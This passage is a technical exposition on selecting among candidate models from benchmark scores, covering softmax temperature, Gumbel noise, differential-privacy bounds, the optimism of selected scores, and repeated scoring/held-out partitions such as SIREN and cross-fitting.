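The prior must be fixed before anyone sees the scores. With equal prior weights, argmax always has a divergence of log K, and the formula gives the earlier bound σ√(2 log K/m), which is 3.0 points for three candidates and 500 items. At τ = 0.1 the average divergence is about 0.03, and the bound falls to about 0.5 points. The possible overstatement therefore depends on how far the items move the weights from the prior, and a long shortlist adds little overstatement if the weights barely move.

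### Argmax with random noise added

A developer can also get softmax by adding random noise to each score and then taking the highest. The noise has to follow the Gumbel distribution, which a computer can generate as G = −log(−log U) from a random number U between 0 and 1. The candidate with the highest value of s_k + τG_k wins. A Gumbel number falls below g with probability exp(−e^(−g)). Multiplying the density of candidate k's noise by the probability that every other candidate falls short, and integrating over g, gives the chance that k wins:

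∫ e^(−g)·exp(−e^(−g)·Σ_j exp((s_j − s_k)/τ)) dg = 1/Σ_j exp((s_j − s_k)/τ)

This equals q_k, so each softmax weight is exactly the probability that its candidate wins a noisy argmax. You don't need to draw the noise unless you plan to deploy a single candidate at random.

The added noise has a standard deviation of 1.28τ. At τ = 0.02 that is 0.026, which is larger than the scores' standard error of 0.0205. The variances add, so a single random draw at this temperature is about as noisy as taking the top score on 195 items instead of 500.

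In exchange, the choice of model depends less on the particular benchmark items. A model can now win partly because of the random numbers drawn, and that luck doesn't inflate its benchmark score. This protection depends on drawing the noise only once, because a developer who redraws until a favourite wins brings back the selection that the noise was meant to weaken.

### A privacy guarantee

The same weights appear in differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about any one record in a data set. A randomised procedure has privacy parameter ε if replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, picks an option with probability proportional to exp(ε × score/(2Δ)), where Δ is the most that one record can change a score. One test item can change an accuracy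 on m items by at most 1/m, so the mechanism is softmax with

ε = 2/(mτ)

The factor of 2 arises because replacing one item can raise the numerator of a weight by a factor of exp(1/(mτ)) and lower the denominator by the same factor. With 500 items and τ = 0.02, the privacy parameter is 0.2, so replacing any one item multiplies a candidate's chance of being picked by at most 1.22. Lowering τ to 0.005 raises the parameter to 0.8, and raising τ to 0.1 lowers it to 0.04.

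The e^ε bound limits how much the drawn candidate's score overstates its accuracy on new items, on average. If one scoring item is replaced with a fresh one and a candidate is drawn again, the new draw doesn't depend on the removed item, so the drawn candidate's expected score on that item equals its accuracy on new items. The original draw's probabilities are within a factor of e^ε of the new draw's, so its expected score on the item is at most e^ε times as high. The overstatement is therefore at most (e^ε − 1) times the accuracy, or about 6.4 points at τ = 0.02 and 1.1 points at τ = 0.1.

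These limits are several times the real overstatement, but they don't assume that errors are normal or that the candidates' errors are related in any particular way. They also extend to repeated use. If a developer draws a candidate, writes new ones in response and draws again on the same items, the privacy parameters add up. Five draws at τ = 0.1 have a combined parameter of 0.2. Ten draws at τ = 0.02 have a combined parameter of 2.0, which gives a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, too large for a useful guarantee.

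The privacy guarantee covers only the names of the drawn candidates. Reading the scores or publishing the weights reveals more about the items than the draws do, and the guarantee does not cover any rewriting based on those numbers. Most development works this way, so in practice the privacy parameter indicates how sensitive a selector is and rarely guarantees anything about a whole project.

### Bayesian and Akaike weights

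*Early-stopped aggregation* (Ohn, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Bayesian analysis combines several models using weights that depend on their marginal likelihoods. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability it gave to the observed data, averaged over its unknown parameters. Its logarithm is a sum over the m observations, so Bayesian weights are softmax weights with the average log-probability per observation as the score and τ = 1/m as the temperature.

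Akaike weights take a similar form, proportional to exp(−AIC/2), where AIC is twice a model's number of parameters minus twice its log-likelihood. The exponent is therefore the total log-likelihood minus the number of parameters. Subtracting the number of parameters corrects for fitting them to the same data used to score the model. Ohn and colleagues include a similar penalty in their exponential weights for the same reason. A frozen shortlist scored on unseen items needs no such penalty because nothing was fitted to those items, but prompts tuned on the scoring items would need one.

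Accuracy is not a log-probability, so a developer who uses the same formula cannot also use the temperature 1/m. With 500 items, τ = 1/m is 0.002, and each extra right answer multiplies a candidate's odds by e. A's lead of five right answers over B would then give odds of 148 to 1, although the standard error of that lead is about 14 answers. Treating reused items as new makes the weights even more overconfident. If a developer scores the shortlist twice on the same items and multiplies the two sets of weights, the result is proportional to exp(2s_k/τ), which halves the temperature without adding any information.

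### How fast the weights move

The derivative of softmax says how much each weight changes when a score changes. Raising candidate k's own score raises its weight at the rate q_k(1 − q_k)/τ, and raising candidate j's score lowers k's weight at the rate q_k·q_j/τ. Together these rates form the Jacobian matrix

(diag(q) − qqᵀ)/τ

If B answers one more of the 500 items correctly, its score rises by 0.002, and at τ = 0.02 its weight rises from 0.36 to 0.38. Under argmax, B's weight would stay at zero through the first four extra correct answers. A fifth would tie B for the top score, and a sixth would raise its weight to one.

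Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, showed that the inverse of the temperature τ determines how fast the weights can change as the scores change. Later work often took the limit to be 1/τ, and one paper reported 1/(4τ). Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the limit is 1/(2τ) in every ℓp norm. The absolute values in column j of the Jacobian add up to 2q_j(1 − q_j)/τ, where q_j is the weight on candidate j. This sum is largest when q_j is one half, where it equals 1/(2τ). The Jacobian is symmetric, so its rows have the same limit, and an interpolation inequality extends it to the norms in between.

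If no score moves by more than e, no weight moves by more than e/(2τ), where τ is the temperature. For a shift of 0.02, about one standard error, the limit is 0.5 at τ = 0.02, 0.1 at τ = 0.1 and 0.01 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.005 the limit is 2, which is uninformative because a weight can't change by more than 1. The weights come closest to the limit when two candidates tie for the lead and the rest are far behind, so softmax, like argmax, is most sensitive to score changes when the leaders are nearly tied. These limits explain why soft weights change less when a developer draws a new partition.

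### What the soft average gives up

Spreading the weight lowers the average score, and the entropy derivation limits by how much. The softmax weights maximise average score plus τ times entropy, so they do at least as well on that sum as argmax, which has the top score and no entropy. Therefore

s_max − Σ q_k s_k ≤ τ·H(q) ≤ τ log K

With three candidates, the limit τ log K is 0.5 points at τ = 0.005, 2.2 points at τ = 0.02 and 11 points at τ = 0.1. The actual shortfalls in the example are much smaller, at 0.1, 0.6 and 1.6 points, because the limit holds for any set of scores, and because at high temperatures the shortfall can't exceed that of equal weights, which is 2 points here.

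A long list of weak candidates can take a large share of the weight, even though the limit grows only logarithmically with the length of the shortlist. Suppose one candidate scores 0.30 and 99 others score 0.23. At τ = 0.02, each weak candidate gets only 3% of the leader's weight, but together they get 75% of the total, and the weighted average score is 0.052 below the top score. A temperature that suits three candidates can therefore be too high for a hundred.

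When the same scores supply both the weights and the values to average, raising a candidate's score can lower the soft average. In the example, at τ = 0.02, raising C's score by one point lowers the soft average by about 0.06 points. C gains weight from A and B, and it is so far behind them that this shift lowers the average more than C's own improvement raises it. The same happens with any candidate whose score is more than one temperature below the average. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the soft average acts partly like a maximum and partly like a mean, and that it can cause problems in learning algorithms. They proposed another smooth operator, whose output never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. The problem does not arise when the weights come from one set of items and the values from another,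 because then a higher held-out score can only raise the average.

### How much optimism remains

Because softmax is smooth, one can use Stein's lemma to calculate how much its average overstates performance on the scoring items. Chetverikov (2024), in *Tuning Parameter Selection in Econometrics*, states that if Z is normal with mean μ and variance v, and g is a differentiable function, then E[(Z − μ)·g(Z)] = v·E[g′(Z)]. The lemma follows from integration by parts. Statisticians use it to correct a model's apparent error on its training data, and the correction requires normal noise.

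Here the function g is the weight of candidate k, Z is its score, and the variance is σ²/m. The derivative of the weight is q_k(1 − q_k)/τ. Adding up over independent candidates gives

E[Σ q_k Z_k] = (σ²/(mτ))·E[Σ q_k(1 − q_k)]

With σ² = 0.21, m = 500 and the weights from the table, the right-hand side is 1.1 points at τ = 0.02 and 0.3 points at τ = 0.1. These are estimates from one set of scores. Averaged over many sets of 500 items, the overstatement at τ = 0.02 is about 0.9 points, because noise usually pushes the scores further apart than 0.30, 0.29 and 0.25, which concentrates the weights. The difference between the estimate and the average grows at lower temperatures. At τ = 0.005, the weights in the table give an estimate of 1.8 points, while the true average is about 1.1. Most sets of scores would give an estimate close to zero, and a few near-ties would give a very large one. The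 lemma does not apply to argmax, the extreme case, because its weights jump.

At a fixed temperature, the overstatement is proportional to 1/m, so doubling the number of items m roughly halves it. Under argmax, when the candidates are equally good, it falls only in proportion to 1/√m. Correlated errors also reduce the overstatement. If each pair of candidates has errors with correlation ρ, the formula gains a factor of 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 cuts an overstatement of 1.1 points to about 0.5. Because the formula divides by τ, raising the temperature can make the remaining overstatement arbitrarily small, but the weights then become less informative about which candidate is best.

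### Temperature compared with the standard error

A temperature is high or low only in relation to the noise in the scores. The table below compares the same four temperatures with the standard error of about 0.02. The third column shows how much the odds between A and B change when noise moves their score difference by its standard error, 0.029. The last two columns are averages over repeated sets of 500 items. Accuracy lost is the average regret of a candidate drawn at random according to the weights. Argmax loses 0.42 points on average, with 1.15 points of optimism.

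| Temperature τ | Standard errors | Change in the odds between A and B | Accuracy lost (points) | Optimism (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 320-fold | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 4.2-fold | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.3-fold | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.03-fold | 2.0 | 0.03 |

When the temperature is a quarter of a standard error, softmax behaves almost like argmax. Ordinary noise changes the odds between two candidates by a factor of hundreds, and both the lost accuracy and the optimism are close to those of argmax. A developer who chooses softmax for steadiness gains little of it at this temperature.

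When the temperature τ is near one standard error, noise still moves the weights, but by amounts that reflect how uncertain the ranking is. At τ = 0.017, the weights in the example are 0.62, 0.35 and 0.03, close to the shares of repetitions in which A, B and C have the top score (63%, 36% and 1%). A developer with no prior opinion about the candidates can therefore read the weights as rough probabilities that each one is the best. C's weight is somewhat too high because softmax weights fall off more slowly than normal probabilities do.

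At a temperature of five standard errors, the weights are steady but carry little information about the ranking. C gets almost a quarter of the weight although it trails by five points, and the expected accuracy drops by 1.6 points. At 50 standard errors, the weights are steady because the rule ignores the scores, which amounts to choosing at random.

These comparisons are for 500 items, and the effect of adding more depends on whether the temperature also changes. If τ stays at 0.02, the weights settle at 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05 as the noise disappears, and the rule then loses 0.6 points of accuracy however many more items the developer collects. If τ shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, it stays at the same number of standard errors. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/m, as in Bayesian weights, it keeps getting smaller relative to the standard error. At τ = 1/m, the standard error is 10 times the temperature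 with 500 items and about 100 times with 50,000, so the rule approaches argmax.

Rigollet and Tsybakov nevertheless recommend a temperature proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, because their setting is different. They take a weighted average of the numerical predictions of M functions and measure its squared error. With a temperature of β/n, where β is at least four times the noise variance, the expected error of the average exceeds that of the best function by at most (β log M)/n. Any rule that picks a single function can, in the worst case, exceed it by order √(log M/n). Quadrupling the data cuts the bound for averaging to a quarter, but the worst-case excess for picking one function only to a half. The gain comes from the curvature of squared error, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel when predictions are averaged. A weighted average of accuracies has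 no such curvature, so the result does not support such a low temperature for a developer who draws one candidate at random or reports a weighted score.

### Rules for setting the temperature

One approach is to balance the two costs of the previous sections. The loss of a softmax draw compared with the best candidate is, on average, at most the shortfall plus the optimism:

expected regret ≤ τ log K + (σ²/(mτ))·(1 − 1/K)

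A higher temperature raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest at

τ = (σ/√m)·√((1 − 1/K)/log K)

which is about 0.016 for three candidates and 500 items, or 0.8 standard errors. For 100 candidates it is 0.0095. Murin and Ercan use a bound of the same form for their filters, T log K + Var/(4T), where T is the temperature and Var is the variance of the noise in the estimated errors. Minimising that bound would give a temperature of 0.010 in the example. Their method then needs only the noise variance as an input. Their algorithm also multiplies each exponential by the length of the filter, which works like a prior in favour of longer filters.

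The two bounds give temperatures that differ by a factor of 1.6, which suggests roughly how precisely such arguments can set a temperature. These temperatures also minimise an upper bound on the loss rather than the loss itself, which in the example is lowest for argmax. Choosing a temperature this way is a reasonable starting point for someone who already wants soft weights, but it doesn't show that soft weights are worth using.

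Lei instead chooses the temperature to keep the weights stable. One item changes the weights by an amount of order 1/(mτ). Independent effects add up like the square root of their number, so the total disturbance from all m items is of order 1/(τ√m), which is the standard error divided by the temperature, apart from a constant. Lei's test and confidence set rely on a normal approximation that requires this ratio to go to zero as the number of items grows. In the worst case, then, the temperature has to shrink more slowly than 1/√m. A temperature of m^(−1/3) meets this condition, and with 500 items it is 0.126, or six standard errors. But the condition only describes a limit, so it doesn't determine whether 0.05 is high enough for 500 items.

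Lei therefore adds a rule that uses the data. The developer lists some temperatures and estimates the instability at each one as follows.

1. Take a random item i and two other random items, j and l.
2. Compute the softmax weights from all items except i and j, and again from all items except i and l. The two calculations differ by one item.
3. For each candidate, multiply the change in its weight by its mark on item i minus its average mark, and add up the results.
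4. Repeat for many random triples and average the squares of the sums. Call the result δ̂².

A temperature passes if m·δ̂² is less than a small fraction, such as 5%, of the variance of the weighted marks. The rule selects the lowest temperature that passes, which gives the sharpest weights that are still stable. When one candidate is far ahead, even quite low temperatures pass. In *Winners with Confidence*, Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024) earlier proposed practical ways to tune such weights for a related test that allows for many tied candidates.

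To a first approximation, m·δ̂² in the example is 90% of the variance at τ = 0.02, so that temperature is far too low. The share falls to 5% at about τ = 0.10, which is five standard errors. If the candidates' marks have a correlation of 0.5, shared errors cancel in the weights, and a temperature of about 0.036 is enough. Scoring every candidate on the same items therefore allows a much sharper rule.

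The rule can choose a temperature that is too low. Removing two items cannot overturn A's lead of five right answers, so at τ = 0.001 the weights hardly change, the estimated instability is close to zero, and the temperature passes. If 0.001 were on the list, the rule would choose it, even though B would lead on a new set of 500 items more than a third of the time. A developer can avoid this by testing temperatures from highest to lowest and stopping at the first one that fails.

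A different remedy for noisy scores is to change the formula so that it becomes sharp only once some candidates are clearly good. *ATLAS* does this. Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, built a system that designs psychology experiments by finding the ones on which competing models of behaviour disagree most. In each round it trains 128 small neural networks, scores them by cross-validation, and draws a few to compete. The weight of model i before normalising is

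w_i = 1 + exp((L_i − c)/τ)

where L_i is its score, c = 0.5 is the score of a model that guesses, and τ = 0.01. The constant 1 is a floor that keeps even the worst model in the draw. A model at chance level has a weight of 2, one at 0.52 has about 8 and one at 0.55 has about 149. In early rounds all the models score close to chance and the draw is nearly uniform. Later, when some fit well, it concentrates on them.

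With the floor, the weights depend on the absolute level of the scores, whereas ordinary softmax uses only the differences between them. Take c = 0.25, the score from guessing on four-option questions, and τ = 0.02. Scores of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.25 then give weights of 0.56, 0.36 and 0.08. If all three scores are 0.05 lower, the weights become 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23, while ordinary softmax gives 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05 in both cases. Evening out the weights near chance level is sensible if score differences there are mostly noise. However, the floor can also give weak models a large combined weight when there are many of them. With the settings in *ATLAS*, 100 models below chance together hold about 40% of the weight, and one model at 0.55 holds the rest.

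Éltető and colleagues compared the offset softmax with drawing models uniformly and with always taking the top few. After the full run, the three methods did not differ significantly on any measure of how well the system recovered a known learning algorithm, though uniform drawing was significantly ahead of the offset softmax after 50 experiments. The exact weighting rule mattered little in this system, where the models are used only to design the next experiment and a poor one does less harm than it would in a product.

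## Why do soft weights depend less on one partition, and what do repeated partitions add?

Suppose candidates A, B and C score 0.30, 0.29 and 0.25 on the 500 scoring items. The developer then shuffles the same 1,000 items and divides them again, and the scores on the new scoring part are 0.29, 0.30 and 0.25. The candidates have answered no new questions, but argmax moves all its weight from A to B. Softmax moves 0.23 of the weight at τ = 0.02 and 0.04 at τ = 0.1.

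The slope of each rule explains the difference. Write d for A's lead over B, which went from +0.01 to −0.01. Under softmax, A's share of the weight that A and B hold together is

1/(1 + exp(−d/τ))

This is an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1/(4τ) at a tie, which is 12.5 at τ = 0.02 and 2.5 at τ = 0.1. Multiplying the slope by the 0.02 change in the lead and by the pair's joint weight (0.95 and 0.76) gives 0.24 and 0.04, very close to the actual shifts. Argmax is flat everywhere except at d = 0, where it jumps from zero to one. Argmax is therefore the steadier rule as long as the lead keeps its sign, but it changes completely when the lead crosses zero.

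Near-tied candidates often change order from one partition to another. Two random halves of the same 1,000 items share 250 items on average, so their scores are related but far from identical. The choice of partition alone gives A's lead a standard deviation of about 0.020, and the lead typically differs by about 0.029 between two partitions. When A and B are a point apart in true accuracy, the leader changes between the two partitions roughly 31% of the time. A shift of 0.029 centred on a tie moves about 0.33 of the softmax weight at τ = 0.02 and 0.05 at τ = 0.1. Softmax with a temperature of one standard error is therefore only moderately steady across partitions.

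The reported score depends on the partition much less than the choice of model does. Moving weight from A to B changes the weighted held-out score only by the weight moved times the difference between their held-out scores. Suppose a second partition swaps the two parts of the first. Argmax picks A under the first partition and B under the second, and each scores 0.29 on its held-out items, so the developer would ship a different model but report the same score.

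### Variation from the pool and from the partition

Let Y be the figure from one partition, meaning the weighted sum of held-out scores. Its variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_pool + V_partition

V_pool is the variance, over different possible pools, of the average figure that a pool would give across all its partitions. V_partition is how much the figure varies between partitions of one pool, averaged over pools. If the developer draws R partitions independently and averages their figures, the variance becomes

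V_pool + V_partition/R

Only the second term shrinks, because every partition uses the same items.

For a single frozen candidate, one can calculate both parts exactly. Let π be the share of the pool that each partition holds out. Over R partitions, a given item lands in the held-out part a random number of times, on average πR. Items that land there more often count for more in the average, and this uneven counting is the whole effect of the partition. Writing σ² for the variance of one mark and M for the number of items in the pool, the variance of the averaged figure is

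(σ²/M) × (1 + (1/π − 1)/R)

The 1 inside the brackets is the pool's contribution to the variance, and the rest is the partition's. With half of the items held out, the bracket is 2 for one partition, 1.2 for five, 1.1 for ten and 1.01 for a hundred. For candidate A on 1,000 items, the standard error falls from 2.05 points with one partition to 1.52 with ten, and more partitions cannot bring it below 1.45.

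Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proves that the same bracket applies when each split is also used to train a model. For example, an analyst might train and test a model on the same data to predict which households in Ghana will be poor 13 years later. Fava shows that the average over splits is approximately normal in large samples, with the variance given by the formula. The model can be of any complexity, and the theorem requires only that the trained model settle towards some limit as the data grow, at any speed.

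In benchmark selection, the weights take the place of the trained model. Softmax weights at a fixed temperature converge to fixed values even if A and B are exactly tied. Argmax weights do not converge in an exact tie, because each new pool can favour a different candidate, so the theorem does not cover that case. This matters for the confidence intervals that developers put around such averages.

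Cross-fitting, which exchanges the two parts of each partition, holds out every item equally often, so the bracket in the formula drops to exactly 1. Five exchanged pairs take as much computation as ten independent partitions and remove the last 10% of excess variance. Fava recommends cross-fitting with a small number of parts, repeated as often as is convenient.

### The SIREN procedure

Zhang and colleagues turn repeated partitioning into a reporting protocol. Their steps are as follows.

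1. Finish the search, freeze the shortlist of K candidates, and set aside a pool of M items that the search never used.
2. Fix the number of partitions R, the size of the scoring part, and the selector with its temperature.
3. For partition r, divide the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
4. Average each candidate's marks on the scoring part to get its score S_rk.
5. Turn the K scores into weights q_rk with the selector.
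6. Average each candidate's marks on the held-out part to get T_rk.
7. Multiply and add to get the partition's figure, Y_r = Σ q_rk T_rk.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for all R partitions, and report the average of the Y_r.

In the example, the first partition gives the candidates weights of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05 at τ = 0.02. If their held-out scores are 0.29, 0.30 and 0.25, the partition's figure is the weighted average, 0.292. The protocol puts an interval around the average across partitions by estimating how much each item influences it. An item influences it directly when it is in the held-out part, and indirectly when it is in the scoring part and shifts the weights. With three independent candidates, the indirect influence adds about 3% to the variance of one partition's figure at τ = 0.1 and about 10% at τ = 0.02.

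Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of R in a simulation with a pool of 500 items, ten candidates with true accuracies between 50% and about 56%, and τ = 0.1. The average width of the 95% interval was 0.0705 with one partition, 0.0547 with five and 0.0525 with ten. Fava's formula, in which the width shrinks with the square root of the bracket, predicts 0.0546 for five partitions and 0.0523 for ten. The match is close because the weights are nearly fixed at this temperature. With unlimited partitions the formula gives 0.0499, only 5% narrower than with ten.

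Adding new items narrows the interval far more than adding partitions. In the same simulation, with ten candidates and five partitions, the interval's width was 0.055 for 500 items and 0.027 for 2,000. Adding partitions can shorten the interval by at most about 29%.

Part of the steadiness comes from mixing candidates and is unrelated to partitions. With 500 items and five partitions, the width fell from 0.081 for two candidates to 0.055 for ten. Nearly equal weights average the ten candidates' separate errors, which partly cancel. This makes the figure more precise, but it then measures a random draw from the ten candidates.

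Ten partitions are enough to get most of the reduction in width, but the published number still depends somewhat on which partitions were drawn. For candidate A with a pool of 1,000 items, the error from the choice of partitions has a standard deviation of 0.46 points after ten partitions. Two teams that used the same stored answers and drew ten partitions each would typically publish figures about 0.65 points apart. With 1,000 partitions each, the difference would be about 0.06 points. When every candidate's marks are already stored, extra partitions require only arithmetic, so there is little reason to stop at ten.

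### Larger gains when each split trains a new model

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, recommend splitting the data repeatedly, each time retraining the algorithm and testing it on the items left over. They measure the benefit as sample gain, the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to give a result as stable as the average of several splits. They found gains well above two.

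In their simulated regression task, each split used 1,000 examples for training and held out 20% of the data for testing. After 200 splits, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression (a simple linear method) and ExtraTrees (which averages many decision trees), 10 for a small neural network, and 15 for a regression on randomly drawn features. They also trained image classifiers on lymph-node scans and fine-tuned language models on Yelp reviews, where the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits.

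These numbers fit a formula that Eve and colleagues derive for K splits:

gain ≈ K/(1 + (K − 1)ω)

The quantity ω, called redundancy, is the test fraction multiplied by the correlation between the errors that two trained models make on the same items. If every trained model errs on the same items, the correlation is 1 and ω equals the test fraction, 0.2, so the gain cannot exceed 5. The formula then gives gains of 4.2 after 20 splits and 4.9 after 200, and the measured gains for ridge regression were 4.1 and 4.8. The random-features regression draws new features at every fit, so its models err on different items, and averaging over splits also averages over many different models.

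Frozen candidates with stored answers are at the unfavourable end of this range. A stored answer that is right in one partition is right in all of them, and likewise if it is wrong, so the correlation is 1 and ω equals the held-out share. When each partition holds out half the data, the gain is at most 2, and ten partitions give a gain of 1.8. In this case the formula is Fava's, rewritten as a comparison with one partition.

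A developer could also run each candidate again for every partition, so that the randomness in its answers averages out too. In Miller's example, where sampling the answers contributes twice as much variance as the choice of questions, the correlation between two runs is one third and the limit rises from 2 to 6. The extra gain comes from the new model runs, though, which the developer could average without any partitioning.

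Retraining on one fixed split, a common practice with neural networks, averages out the randomness of training but not the error due to which items happen to be in the test set. Eve and colleagues point out that only a new split reduces that error. To help researchers decide when to stop adding splits, they estimate the redundancy after three. Across 663 simulated configurations, this estimate had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the eventual gain, so a high early value is a good sign that more splits will add little.

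### Averaging hard picks gives soft weights

A developer can avoid softmax by using argmax on every partition and averaging the resulting weights. Candidate k's average weight is then its win frequency, the share of partitions in which it has the top score. Argmax gives all the weight to one candidate in each partition, but averaging can spread the weight across several.

The idea of stabilizing a choice by repeating it on altered data goes back at least to Leo Breiman's *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (1996). Breiman called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can greatly change its result. His main example was choosing a subset of variables for a regression. He stabilized such procedures by perturbing the data many times, repeating the selection each time and averaging the predictions. Bagging, which he introduced the same year, does this with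 bootstrap samples, which are new data sets drawn with replacement from the original.

Yuhong Yang's *Adaptive Regression by Mixing* (2001) describes an algorithm that fits every candidate regression on a random half of the data, measures its prediction errors on the other half, and turns those errors into exponential weights. The algorithm repeats this for many random splits and averages the weights. The weights from a single split are as concentrated as Bayesian weights, so most of the softness comes from the averaging.

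In *Analyzing Bagging* (2002), Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu showed that when a yes-or-no decision depends on whether an estimate passes a threshold, such averaging replaces the jump at the threshold with a smooth curve. When the true value lies exactly at the threshold, the variance of the decision falls from 1/4 to 1/12. They also showed that random halves of the data drawn without replacement do about as well as bootstrap samples and take less computing.

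The same analysis applies to A and B. Let D be A's lead over B on the whole pool of 1,000 items. Over many random halves, A's lead varies around D with a standard deviation of 0.0204, so A wins a fraction Φ(D/0.0204) of the partitions, where Φ is the cumulative normal probability. If A leads by one percentage point on the pool (D = 0.01), it wins 69% of partitions and B wins 31%. Softmax applied to the scores on the whole pool gives almost the same split at a temperature of about 0.013.

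Win frequencies therefore behave like softmax weights whose temperature adjusts to the noise. If the scores of A and B have a correlation of 0.5, the partition noise in their difference shrinks and the matching temperature falls to about 0.009, without the developer setting it. An extra rule, such as the inflated argmax, can then turn the averaged weights into a set of candidates. The inflated argmax returns every candidate close enough to the lead.

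A candidate's win frequency over repeated partitions of one pool cannot be read as the probability that it is the best. Suppose A and B are equally good. With half partitions, the chance lead in the pool has the same standard deviation as the partition noise, so every win frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In one pool out of ten, one of the two candidates wins at least 95% of the partitions.

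Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that compared two candidates on pools of 500 items, with five half partitions each. They recorded the share of partitions whose winner differed from the majority winner. For equally good candidates, the average share should be one fifth by this argument, and they found 0.201, so about four of five partitions agreed on a winner even though neither candidate was better. The share fell to 0.114 when true accuracy differed by about 4 points and to 0.057 when it differed by about 5.5 points.

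### Averaging scores, weights or held-out results

With several partitions, a developer can average the scores, the weights or the held-out results. The example with exchanged halves shows how these differ. A scores 0.30 and then 0.29, B scores 0.29 and then 0.30, and C scores 0.25 both times.

Averaging the scores before applying the selector gives A and B 0.295 each. As the number of partitions grows, a candidate's average score approaches its score on the whole pool, so this amounts to selecting once on all 1,000 items. The pick then no longer depends on the partition, but no items are held out, so the winning score again overstates the winner's accuracy.

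Averaging the weights gives the developer a single set to deploy. A and B each get 0.5 under argmax and 0.48 under softmax at τ = 0.02.

SIREN averages the held-out results, which gives a performance figure but no weights. Under argmax, both partitions give 0.29, so the average is 0.29. The weights must be multiplied by the held-out scores within each partition, while the two sets of items are still separate. Multiplying the averaged weights by the averaged held-out scores gives 0.295, which is optimistic because each item has then helped both to set the weights and to test them. The bias is smaller with softmax at τ = 0.02, where the correct order gives 0.2916 and averaging first gives 0.2928.

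Some researchers take the median over splits instead of the mean. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, compared six closely related ways of estimating how much weight people gain when they quit smoking, using records of 1,566 people. On a single split, the six estimates typically spanned 0.15 kg. They spanned 0.07 kg when the methods that use splits were run on 100 splits and the median was taken. The confidence intervals were still 1.6 to 2.0 kg wide, because repeating the splits does not add people to the study.

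The median protects against a few extreme partitions, but it suits benchmark selection less well than the mean. The median of a candidate's argmax weights is one if the candidate wins more than half of the partitions and zero if it wins fewer, so the weight again jumps between zero and one. Extreme values are also rare in held-out results, which lie between zero and one. When the results are roughly normal and there are many partitions, the median has about 1.6 times the partition variance of the mean.

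The mean and the typical result can rank candidates differently. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 Yelp reviews per split. XLM-RoBERTa won on most single splits but occasionally failed to learn, which left BERT with a slightly higher mean. BERT ranked first in 24% of runs that used a single split and in 56% of runs that averaged 20 splits. Ranking by win frequency or median would favour XLM-RoBERTa and ignore the failures. Frozen candidates can't fail in training, so this conflict mainly affects developers who retrain on every split.

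### How large should the scoring part be?

A larger scoring part makes the ranking more reliable but leaves fewer items for measuring performance. The table shows this trade-off for a pool of 1,000 items. The second and third columns describe the argmax pick on one partition. The last two give the standard error, in points, of a held-out score for a fixed candidate with an accuracy of 0.30.

| Scoring share | Chance of picking A | Accuracy lost (points) | Standard error, 1 partition | Standard error, 10 partitions |
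|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 0.68 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 50% | 63% | 0.42 | 2.05 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 67% | 0.34 | 3.24 | 1.71 |

With one partition, raising the scoring share from 20% to 80% halves the accuracy lost but doubles the standard error. With ten partitions, the standard error rises only from 1.47 to 1.71 points, and with a hundred, even the 80% design has a standard error of 1.48. Repetition therefore lets the developer use a larger scoring part with little loss of precision. Fava makes the same argument for using a larger training part, since more training data usually produce a better model, but he warns that his approximation may be poor when the held-out part is very small compared with the sample.

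The scoring share also changes the weights, because it acts as a temperature for win frequencies. If A leads B by one point on the pool, then on the same evidence A beats B in 60% of partitions with a 20% scoring part, 69% with half, and 84% with an 80% scoring part. Larger scoring parts overlap more, so their winners agree more often. Even when two candidates are equally good, one of them wins at least 95% of partitions in about four pools out of ten with 80% scoring parts, compared with one in ten with half. A win frequency is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring share.

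The share of items used for scoring also determines what the reported figure measures. With 200 scoring items, it measures how well the selector does with 200 items, and a developer who makes the final choice with all 1,000 should do slightly better. For A, B and C under argmax, the difference is 0.36 points when 20% of the items are used for scoring and 0.02 points when 80% are.

### Limits of reusing one pool

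If the worse model scores higher on the pool, more partitions only make that result more consistent. A is truly one point better than B, but B leads on about 31% of pools of 1,000 items. On those pools, the averaged scores, win frequencies and softmax weights all favour B, and more reliably as R grows. Another team using the same items would reproduce the result, so only new items could show that B's lead was luck.

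Related items can bias the held-out score in a less obvious way. If a random partition puts some of the questions about one DROP passage in the scoring part and the rest in the held-out part, a candidate that happened to do well on that passage gains in both parts. Its held-out score is then inflated by some of the same luck that got it chosen, and averaging over partitions does not remove this bias. The developer can avoid it by keeping all the questions about a passage in the same part.

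The mix of questions in a pool can also differ from the mix users will ask. Suppose half of the pool is mathematics and half is law. A answers 40% of the mathematics items and 20% of the law items correctly, and B answers 28% and 30%. A leads on the pool, 0.30 to 0.29. If four out of five real requests are about law, A's accuracy in use is 0.24 and B's is 0.296. Repeated random partitions would not reveal this problem, because each has about the same mixture as the pool.

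Stratified partitions keep the mixture the same in both parts, which reduces only the partition's share of the variance. Eve and colleagues found that stratifying by class changed almost nothing for their three convolutional image classifiers trained on balanced classes. Stratifying halved the single-split variance in accuracy for a fourth model, which had barely learned the task and often gave the same answer to every image. To correct the mixture, the developer has to know what users ask and weight the items accordingly.

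## Can a valid confidence interval be put around a selected result?
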